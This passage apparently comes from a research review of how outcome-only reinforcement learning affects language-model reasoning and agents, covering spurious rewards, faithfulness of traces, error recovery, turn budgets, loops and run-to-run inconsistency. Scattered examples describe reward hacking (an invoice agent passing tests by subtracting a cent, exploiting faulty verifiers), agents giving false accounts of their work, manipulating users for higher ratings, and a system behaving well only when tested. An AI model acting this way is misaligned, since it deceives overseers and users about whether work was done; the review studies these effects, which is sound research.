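The distinction matters for a dispute about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Other researchers had found that a model without this training catches up with its trained version on Pass@K when K is large, and concluded that training only makes the model find existing solutions more efficiently. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts, because many of its right answers came from flawed reasoning. The AIME 2025 result is stronger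 evidence because those problems appeared after the model's training data ended.

The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on a test with many physics problems. An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, so individual verdicts may be wrong. The researchers had it check each solution several times, and the advantage on AIME remained even when they counted reasoning as correct only if it passed every check.

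Wen and colleagues also ran the training themselves and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. This conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that the share stayed almost constant. The two studies used related models and training problems, but Wen's model was more than four times as large, and different judges assessed the reasoning. A larger model may produce more solutions with sound reasoning for training to reinforce, but neither study tested this. After 180 steps in Wen's run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its right answers to the easier problems still had flawed reasoning.

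### Gains from random rewards

Training can raise a model's accuracy even when the reward doesn't select for better reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
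|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about the answer, so under the plain policy gradient its effects would cancel out on average. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move the policy. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 5% to at most 6%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never blocks an increase, though it can block a decrease. The random updates therefore don't quite cancel, and behaviors the model already favors become more frequent.

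One such habit was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included such code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random and other poor rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly gained little from poor rewards or got worse.

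Later work has disputed how much of the gain was real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies of this kind, including this one, set the starting score too low, and that training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen and also found that the starting accuracy was probably an underestimate.

That study's main explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the missing text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In the original experiments, correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

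Memory of the test may not fully explain why models improve with random or otherwise poor rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the problems used for training did not overlap with Qwen's earlier data, though this would not rule out familiarity with the test. It finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change entropy, and treats lower entropy as a way to stabilise training, not as a substitute for a real reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that poor rewards also helped a non-Qwen model, Llama, on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on the other tasks it tested.

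In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effects of training depended on both the starting model and the prompt. Given the same attempts and the same random rewards, one version of OLMo-2 changed more than another. Training on meaningless strings of tokens had very different effects depending on whether they followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as unresolved, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

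These results weaken claims of better reasoning that rest only on Qwen models' higher scores on old tests. They are less of a problem for the AIME 2025 result from Wen and colleagues, because they used newer problems and checked the reasoning itself.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A trace can also look sound but be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A faithful trace can still be incorrect, since bad reasoning may have determined the answer.

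Outcome-only reward might make reasoning traces more faithful because it doesn't score their text. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) added cues to prompts, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C, and checked whether models mentioned a cue when it influenced their answer. Reasoning models did so more often than ordinary ones. The paper suggests this is because ordinary models are trained with rewards based on human preferences, which may favour simple, confident explanations over an honest account of what swayed the answer.

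*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar difference using a score for how much the answer depends on the written steps. On mathematics, DeepSeek's general-purpose V3.2 scored 4% and its R1-32B scored 91%. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because the models differ in many ways and DeepSeek trained R1-32B to imitate the full R1. The pattern also did not hold for xAI's Grok-4, whose reasoning version scored lower than its ordinary version on a different task.

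*RFEval* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It altered models' reasoning and checked whether their later reasoning and answers changed accordingly. It found that reinforcement learning after other training can make reasoning traces less faithful, and suggests that rewarding only answers can produce accurate models whose stated reasoning doesn't reflect how they reach those answers. Because the evidence is divided, outcome-only reward has no established general effect on faithfulness.

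### When selection by results improves reasoning

Selecting attempts by their final answers works best when guesses are rarely right. Suppose a model solves a problem soundly in 20% of attempts and guesses in the rest. With four possible answers, a quarter of the guesses are right, so half of all its right answers are lucky. With 1,000 possible answers, only about 0.4% of its right answers are lucky. Even with four options, training discourages guessing on average, because sound reasoning is right more often. But if the model has no sound approach to a question, every attempt is a guess, and training can only reinforce the guesses that were right. This fits the high share of right answers with flawed reasoning on GPQA-Diamond.

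Having many possible answers doesn't help if the model has memorized the right one or the verifier accepts wrong results. Suppose the tests for the online shop check only three invoices. An agent could subtract a cent from those three and pass every time without identifying the rounding fault, and training would reinforce that trick as strongly as a real repair. According to *Checking the Checkers*, whether a model exploits a faulty verifier depends partly on its existing behavior, since training can't reinforce a trick the model never tries.

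Outcome-only rewards also put little pressure on steps that don't affect the result, such as the garbled sentence about face masks. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese may be another example, since a solution can switch languages and still be right. Wen and colleagues attribute the mixing to flaws in the underlying model's reasoning, but their theorem is about correctness, not readability. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, so making reasoning more readable can make it slightly less accurate.

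Uesato and colleagues expect results and reasoning to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other work, a bad step can improve the score, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting greater satisfaction. Agents fall between these cases. If the invoice agent wrongly concludes that the printing file causes the fault, it will probably edit that file and fail the tests. But if it gives a false account of a repair it has already made, the score stays the same because no later action depends on the account. The Sokoban agent in *RAGEN* likewise solved its puzzle after writing false statements about the board.

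## What outcome-trained agents do better and worse, turn by turn

An agent can succeed more often after training because it makes fewer mistakes or because it recovers from more of them. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in small models trained on final results. The models got better at recovering from mistakes, but the average quality of their individual moves did not improve. Results on repeated and wasted actions are less consistent across studies and seem to depend on the starting model and the task as well as the reward.

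### Comparing moves from the same position

Trained and untrained agents reach different positions, so comparing the average quality of their actions would confuse how good the actions are with how difficult the positions are. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues collected positions from the middle of episodes, half from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and half from the same model after GRPO training. At each position, they gave both models the same history, sampled 16 possible next actions from each, and compared the average quality of the two sets.

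In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In this version, unlike the one in *RAGEN*, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so the researchers could compute the exact value of every move by working backwards from the goal. They calculated this value assuming perfect play afterwards, within the remaining turns, and it shrinks by 5% for each extra move needed to reach the goal. A step in the wrong direction usually adds two moves, one to take it and one to undo it, so it lowers the value by about 10%.

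The other task was DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent submits a whole program at every turn, sees the test results, and can revise its program for up to ten turns. Here the quality of an action was the share of tests the program passed.

The trained model did better than the original model in only 42.8% of FrozenLake positions and 46.8% of coding positions. Its average quality was no higher than the original's, and possibly slightly lower.

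Zhu and colleagues also tracked the change during training. They took 512 fixed positions from the original model's episodes and sampled eight actions at each position from successive versions of the agent. In the coding task, the average score for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average score for single turns fell by 0.097. The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake.

An agent can score lower on single turns without playing worse overall. It might submit a rough program to find out which tests fail, then write a better one. In FrozenLake, it has 70 turns, so a short detour rarely stops it from reaching the goal. Part of the decline in single-turn scores may therefore reflect inefficiency that the reward doesn't penalize.

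### Better recovery without fewer mistakes

When the researchers put an error into the episode first, however, the trained model chose the better action in most positions and finished the task more often. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept it if it ended farther from the goal. In the coding task, they had a smaller model alter the program and kept the change if the program then passed fewer tests.

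| | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all positions | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acts better, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original model finishes the task after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model finishes the task after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Zhu and colleagues call these constructed errors proxies, because a random move may differ from the mistakes an agent makes on its own. But they found a similar result with natural errors in BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools. They took 191 episodes, about half from each model, stopped each one after a failed tool call, and had both models take the next action. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

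The trained model's advantage also grew during an episode. It was no better than the original in early turns, and sometimes worse, but it did better in later turns. This may be the same effect, because a mistake is more likely to have happened by then.

After training, the agents corrected 41.4% of failed calls at the next action, which is more than before training but still less than half. This is compatible with *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), which reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning often struggle with tasks that require exploration and adapt inefficiently from trial and error.

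One reason training might teach recovery better than avoidance is that the policy gradient discourages a mistake less as the agent gets better at recovering from it. Suppose the invoice agent succeeds 80% of the time from a sound position and can recover from half of its mistakes. A mistake then lowers its chance of success from 80% to 40%. If the agent learns to recover from 90% of its mistakes, the same mistake lowers the chance only to 72%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, so training discourages the mistake only a fifth as strongly. No experiment has isolated this effect in Zhu's agents, but it would produce the pattern those agents showed.

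Better recovery doesn't help if an action can't be undone. The invoice agent can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back incorrect invoices it emailed to customers. The following made-up agents work for 20 turns and fail if they leave any mistake unrepaired.

| | Agent before training | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake at each turn | 2% | 3% |
| Share of mistakes it can repair | 50% | 80% |
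| Success rate if mistakes can be repaired | 82% | 89% |
| Success rate if mistakes are permanent | 67% | 54% |

A developer who tested both agents in a sandbox, where every mistake is reversible, would wrongly choose the trained one for a live system with permanent consequences. Zhu and colleagues give financial and database operations as examples where this matters.

### Small changes over many turns

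The trained model solved tasks that the original hardly ever solved, which is surprising if its single actions didn't improve on average. Zhu and colleagues gave both models up to 128 attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts, whereas in the earlier studies of single-turn mathematics the original model caught up.

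Their explanation is that training changes how reliably the model puts plausible actions together. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they measured how unlikely the original model found each action, using the negative logarithm of its probability. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original model's own, and the two sets of values overlapped a lot. They then compared the log-probabilities that the two models gave to whole successful episodes. The trained model's was higher than the original's by about 228 for the trained model's successes, while the difference was about 26 for the original model's successes.

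Small changes in the probability of each action can compound into a large difference over a long episode. If training makes the right action 10% more likely at each of 50 turns, the full sequence of right actions becomes about 117 times more likely.

The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. The whole-episode figures include the reasoning traces and the single-action figures don't, so some of the difference between them may come from changes in wording. Any policy also gives its own episodes a higher log-probability, on average, than a different policy does. The figures therefore show that training changed the model's behaviour over whole episodes, but not which of the changes made it more successful.

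### What happens when turns are scarce

An agent that relies on recovery needs enough turns to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of turns and telling the agent how many it had left. They measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. In the table, BudgetMix is a training method they propose, and the other trained model always had the full number of turns during training. All figures are for the four-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

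| Task and full turn limit | Turns allowed | Original model | Standard training | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Coding, 10 | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool use (BFCL), 24 | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries, 10 | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
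| | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

The model from standard training beat the original on every task when it had all its turns, but had no advantage on any task when it had only a quarter of them. The reversal was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model on the coding task, where success with a quarter of the turns fell from 42.8% before training to 31.5% after.

Some tasks become impossible with so few turns, but that can't explain the coding result, because a single correct program would be enough. The agent's unfamiliarity with lower turn limits might explain part of it. Under standard training, its instructions always stated the full limit, so it never practised working with fewer turns. With ten turns available, it could have learned to spend the early ones gathering information, a sensible approach that would be wasteful with only two or three.

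Zhu and colleagues first tried to solve the problem with finer feedback. In FrozenLake, they could reward each move by its exact value, which made performance much steadier across turn limits. GiGPO, which credits turns separately by comparing actions taken from the same state, also made performance much steadier. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model's success rate was 38.4% with GiGPO and 38.5% with PPO, compared with 28.7% with GRPO. The larger model reached 34.6% with GiGPO, barely above its 34.0% before training.

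These methods helped much less on the more realistic tasks. In tool use, the smaller model reached only 3.4% with GiGPO and 4.2% with PPO. Even scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model that rated every action from 0 to 10, did not work consistently as feedback across tasks.

BudgetMix keeps the final score as the only reward but varies how many turns the agent is allowed. For each task in a batch, it picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns and includes that limit in the agent's instructions. An agent that runs out of turns gets a reward of zero.

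Under a short turn limit, the final score reflects extra moves that wouldn't affect it under a longer one. Suppose the goal in FrozenLake is six moves away and the agent takes a detour that adds two. The agent still scores 1 if the limit is 70 turns, but it scores 0 if the limit is seven, so training penalises the detour.

Across both models, all four tasks and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised success over standard training by an average of 7.5 percentage points when the agent had a quarter of its turns, 5.3 points when it had half, and about 1.3 points when it had all of them. With BudgetMix, the quality of single moves stayed level or rose slightly during training. The decline in these experiments came from combining outcome-only reward with a fixed and generous turn limit, so outcome-only reward doesn't have to make single moves worse.

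It is uncertain how far this applies to the agents that companies deploy. Zhu and colleagues trained only small models, with up to about eight billion parameters, and could reliably measure the quality of single actions in only two tasks. Much larger models may make fewer careless moves to begin with, or may already have trained under many turn limits.

### Loops and repeated actions

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied loops and redundant actions by varying the reward. It trained agents on the household tasks in ALFWorld and the science tasks in ScienceWorld. The agents received rewards for the final score and also for planning, exploring and reflecting steps that met simple rules for being helpful. The added rewards reduced redundant actions and improved recovery from errors, and a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded in 83.6% of the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

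*RLVMR* also found that agents repeated actions more often after ordinary GRPO training, according to *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This is more direct evidence that training can worsen loops than the finding that extra rewards reduce redundant actions. That reduction doesn't prove that the final score caused the redundancy, since the starting model might have had the same habit.

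Liu and colleagues tracked repetition during GRPO training on ALFWorld, without varying the reward. Wherever the agent had repeated an action, they had it choose again ten times, and they called the repetition highly consistent if it chose the same action at least five times. The share of repetitions that were highly consistent grew during training, so the agent became more consistent in repeating some actions.

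They argue that the final score isn't the main cause, because the repeated actions they examined were more common in failed episodes than in successful ones. On average, training should therefore discourage them. If the agent takes a bad action with probability q, and the action adds r to the chance of failure, the average push on it is:

−r · q · (1 − q)

This is negative whenever the agent sometimes does something else. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to similarity between turns. In ALFWorld, the history at one turn looks much like the history at the next, and the agent has few actions to choose from. An update that encourages a good action can therefore also encourage it where it is useless. To test this, they updated the model on one action and measured how its other probabilities changed. The probability of the same action in a different situation shifted most.

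This spillover can keep an agent repeating itself. Suppose each repetition adds 0.2 to the chance of failure, while updates on similar good actions push the probability of repeating up with a constant strength of 0.03. If the agent repeats itself half the time, the correction from failures is 0.05, which outweighs the spillover, so it repeats itself less. At 90%, the correction is only 0.018, so it repeats itself more. In this example, an agent that starts below about 82% settles at about 18%, while one that starts above 82% repeats itself more and more.

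Under this account, outcome-only reward can still be partly to blame. Liu and colleagues accept that a separate penalty for each bad action would make the correction stronger relative to the spillover. In their model, training on the final score pushes the agent in the right direction, but sometimes too weakly.

*DeLoop* (2026) gives a more direct comparison of feedback on single actions with feedback on whole episodes. It trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to avoid loops. The agent looped in 15.0% of runs when trained with a penalty for every looping action, and in 47.3% when trained with a single reward for each episode. Because that single reward was based on looping rather than task success, the result is evidence about whether to attach feedback to actions or episodes more than about rewarding outcomes. When the software cut off old parts of the history, the per-action penalty reduced looping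 from 65.3% of tasks to 24.7%, but success rose only from 18.0% to 25.7%.

In other experiments, training on results removed most repetition. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), agents first learned command-line work by imitation and then trained with GRPO. Across three comparisons, exact repetitions per episode fell from 34.9–48.1 to 1.0–1.2. The agents retried the identical command after about half of all errors before GRPO, and after less than 1% of them afterwards. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports significantly fewer invalid actions with outcome-driven training, on the same two sets of tasks as *RLVMR*.

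Some repetitions hurt an agent's chances of finishing the task more than others, which may explain part of the disagreement. An agent that repeats itself 40 times in an episode will probably run out of turns or space for its history, so even a final score penalises the habit strongly, but an agent that looks in the same cupboard twice may still finish the task easily. *Don't Mask the Environment* compares agents before and after GRPO, so it shows that the training can remove severe loops, but not how it compares with training on other rewards.

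How a model is prepared before reinforcement learning also affects how often it repeats invalid actions. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) compared ways of preparing a model for GRPO, including imitation and on-policy warmup, which trains the model on its own attempts. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, about half the episodes contained an invalid action with either method. But immediate repeats of an invalid action made up 3.93% of all actions after imitation, compared with 0.66% after the warmup. This fits the advice from Liu and colleagues to make bad actions rare enough before reinforcement learning begins that the final score can still correct them.

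Taking more valid actions also explains little of the improvement from GRPO. In the same study, a four-billion-parameter model that had gone through the warmup improved its success rate by 49.3 percentage points during GRPO, while its share of valid actions rose by only 0.9 points. Most of its actions were already valid, so it must have learned to choose better ones or combine them better.

### Search agents that stop too early

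Rewarding only the final outcome can also lead agents to use tools such as web search too little. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained search agents with two kinds of reward. One depended only on the final answer, and the other also gave credit for finding and citing the facts that supported it. Under both rewards, the agents first learned to make fewer tool calls, which helped them finish before they ran out of space. With the answer-only reward, the number of calls then rose slightly, but after that it kept falling as the agents found shortcuts.

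On questions that all the agents could answer, the agent rewarded only for its answers cited fewer pages and satisfied fewer of the checks on its evidence than it had before reinforcement learning. Making fewer calls is an improvement if the missing ones were redundant, but this agent also lost supporting evidence. Because the researchers changed the reward, this is good evidence that the answer-only reward contributed to the shortcuts. Late in training, the agents with the richer reward also scored slightly higher on their answers.

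*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem in long tasks, where agents stop and guess before they have enough evidence. Whether training encourages this depends on how often the guesses succeed, as with guesses in mathematics, and also on how much the agent would gain by searching longer.

### Switching between ideas and thinking too long

Reasoning traces can be disorderly too. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call underthinking, in which a model abandons a promising idea before working it out. They used another model to divide the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into separate ideas, often marked by words such as "alternatively". On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained 418% more switches between ideas than right ones, and 225% more tokens. Wrong answers also contained more switches on the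 two other tests, one in mathematics and one in science.

Harder problems would produce some of this difference even if the reasoning were sound, because a model that is stuck should try something else. The researchers therefore used two other models to judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one idea that passed this check. In one example, the model abandoned a promising first idea after 411 tokens and finished with a guess after 7,681 tokens in all.

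The 70% figure may be too high. In a check on 90 answers, the judging models wrongly accepted about 18% of bad ideas. If such errors were independent, a trace with five bad ideas would have a 63% chance of having at least one accepted, and a trace with 25 would almost certainly have one accepted. There is stronger evidence that at least some of the switching was harmful. When the researchers made QwQ less likely to write words that signal a switch, its accuracy improved without further training.

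Wang and colleagues observed finished models without varying their training, so their results don't show that outcome-only reward causes underthinking. *SmartSwitch* (2025) has the same limitation. It also found more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers, but it studied a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, which could have learned the habit from the examples it imitated.

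Agents can also think for too long when they should act. The invoice agent might write several pages about possible causes of the rounding fault when it could run a test to find the cause. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) studied the trade-off between thinking and acting in 19 models that repaired real software faults, and compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. These were also finished models, and they differed in far more than their rewards. To find out whether the reward causes either habit, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and count the abandoned ideas and delayed actions in each.

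## Inconsistency between runs in frontier models

An agent can also handle a task well in one run and fail it in the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency in frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and found that failures became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. But its measure of inconsistency can rise when an agent improves, and the paper did not test whether outcome-only reward causes the inconsistency. Studies that compare models before and after outcome-only training mostly find that it makes answers to short problems more alike from run to run.

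### What error-incoherence measures

The measure splits a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much single runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

On coding tasks, each test counts as 1 if the agent's code passes it and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. Suppose the invoice agent passes a single test with probability p. Its average result is p, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is p(1 − p). The two add up to 1 − p, which is simply the failure rate. Therefore:

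error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

| Chance of passing | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 18% |

An agent that always fails scores 0 on error-incoherence, and one that fails one time in ten scores 0.9. If training raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises even though its runs agree more often, because the measure describes the remaining failures and not how erratic the agent is overall.

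With several tests, error-incoherence is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tests divided by the sum of 1 − p, where p is the agent's chance of passing a given test. This is the chance that the agent would pass on a new attempt at a test it failed, if that failure is picked at random from all the runs.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of error-incoherence based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that if the model gives a single letter in each run, this formula treats its most common answer as its average behaviour. When that answer is right, the bias almost vanishes and error-incoherence is close to 1, however rare the mistakes are. A model that is right in 29 of 30 runs therefore gets about the same score as one that is right in 12 and splits the other 18 evenly between two wrong answers. This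 problem makes individual scores hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain the findings of Hägele and colleagues, who saw similar trends with a squared-error version and used stated probabilities instead of single letters for their main results on frontier models.

### Longer attempts and less consistent failures

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. These models were current in mid-2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. The tasks were two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA and MMLU), 500 real software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt changed between some attempts, so part of the variance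 in those results comes from the prompt.

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took, and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. In one extreme case, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run.

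Models also make more mistakes on the questions they reason about longest, so the result might seem obvious. But in the single-test case, more mistakes mean lower error-incoherence. For the measure to rise with difficulty, failures on easy questions must tend to recur, perhaps because the model lacks a fact, while failures on hard questions come and go. (A wrong answer key would also look like a recurring failure, because the calculation assumes that the keys are right.)

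To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although average scores were similar. This can happen when failures are distributed differently across tests. For example, an agent might always pass test A and never pass test B in short attempts, but pass each test half the time in long ones. It would pass 50% of the tests either way, but its error-incoherence would be 0 in the short attempts and 0.5 in the long ones.

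The split still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. A question might have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can, so longer attempts would vary more with any model. Or a run that starts badly might need more actions to finish. On SWE-bench, some long attempts may also have failed because they hit the limit of 250 messages or one hour. The researchers scored those attempts as if the agent had changed nothing.

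Another result suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself cause incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may help models notice and correct mistakes. Unusually long reasoning at a fixed budget may instead mean that the model is struggling.

### Larger models and averaged answers

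Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Both patterns can come from ordinary improvement, as in this made-up example with 100 easy and 100 hard coding tasks, each with one test:

| Tasks | Model | Never solves | Sometimes solves | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Smaller | 10 | 90, with an 80% chance each | 0.51 |
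| Easy | Larger | 5 | 95, with a 99% chance each | 0.16 |
| Hard | Smaller | 80 | 20, with a 50% chance each | 0.06 |
| Hard | Larger | 40 | 60, with a 50% chance each | 0.21 |

The larger model is better at both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, it avoids most occasional mistakes, so most of its remaining failures happen on every run. On hard tasks, it succeeds half the time at many tasks the smaller model never solved, so failures that were consistent become inconsistent.

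Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. In theory, averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and the results closely matched this. If variance makes up half the error of a single answer, it makes up 3% after averaging 32. Agents can seldom use this method while acting, because actions such as emailing a customer can't be averaged or undone.

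### Objections to the conclusions

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics argue that the word "incoherence" overstates the results. Under the measure used, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never fails can have an incoherence score close to 1 if its rare failures vary. The score doesn't measure whether a model can follow a plan over many steps, which is what people usually mean by a coherent agent. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues mostly write of incoherence in errors, and explain that the measure concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur.

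Another dispute is about model size. The paper states that larger and more capable systems are often more incoherent, but in most of its comparisons of language models, error-incoherence fell or stayed level as size increased. The clearest support came from a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations, some by intelligence and others by coherence, and from an experiment with tiny models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is a fairer summary.

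In that experiment, the tiny models learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. However, a tiny model can miss the lowest point simply because it calculates badly, so its bias is weak evidence about wrong goals. Measuring bias would still detect a system that steadily pursued a wrong goal, since it would produce the same unwanted result each time, but only if the system revealed that goal during the test. A system that behaved well whenever it was being tested would show no error.

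Hägele and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. They note that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction, and training routinely produces them. The argument shows that coherent behaviour takes work, but it doesn't show that the work will fail or that consistency is harder to train than the right goal.

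Error-incoherence also combines failures with different causes. If the invoice agent reads at turn 1 that it must not edit the printing file and edits it at turn 40, it may have lost track of the instruction. In another run, it may damage a shared file because it never checked which other programs use it. Or it may have all the relevant information and still judge badly. One proposal for telling these causes apart is to repeat the failed runs with two changes. If repeating the instruction just before the edit prevents the mistake, the agent had lost track of it. If an explicit option to ask for more information prevents the mistake, the agent had failed to look. Failures that persist despite both changes are more likely to come from bad judgement. Without such a test, a rise in error-incoherence with length could come from any mixture of the three.

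### What the study shows about the reward

Hägele and colleagues say that they did not explore why errors become less consistent over longer attempts. They tested finished models and never varied the training reward. They came closest to doing so when they compared Qwen3 models at three stages (before instruction training, after it, and after reasoning training), but there they reported only accuracy, not error incoherence.

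Two of their other results suggest that inconsistency doesn't require outcome-only reward. The tiny models learned only by imitation, with no reward, and their error-incoherence still rose as they took more steps. Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which the researchers don't class as reasoning models, mostly showed the same relationship between size and error-incoherence as Qwen3, though Llama 3 did not on the hardest MMLU questions. This second result is weaker evidence because the developers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 may also have used some reinforcement learning. Outcome-only reward could still make inconsistency worse.

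### Outcome training narrows a model's answers

There is better evidence on how rewarding final answers changes the variety of a model's outputs. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama models that other researchers had trained with GRPO, with a reward for correctness only. They then measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in K attempts (Pass@K).

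The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but less likely to find some that it had found only rarely.

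Two problems are enough to show the effect. The figures are invented:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average success in one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average chance of success within 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |
| Average chance that two runs differ | 23% | 9% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.14 | 0.08 |

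After training, the model is better on average and more consistent, partly because it now always fails problem B. If training had instead raised its success rate on problem B from 2% to 50%, two runs would differ more often on that problem, and error-incoherence would be higher. Even in this simple case, the effect on consistency depends on which problems the model gets better at.

Wen and colleagues later objected that many of the original models' right answers came from flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the original model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. But their problems needed only a single answer, and the crossover did not appear in the multi-turn agents that Zhu and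 colleagues trained.

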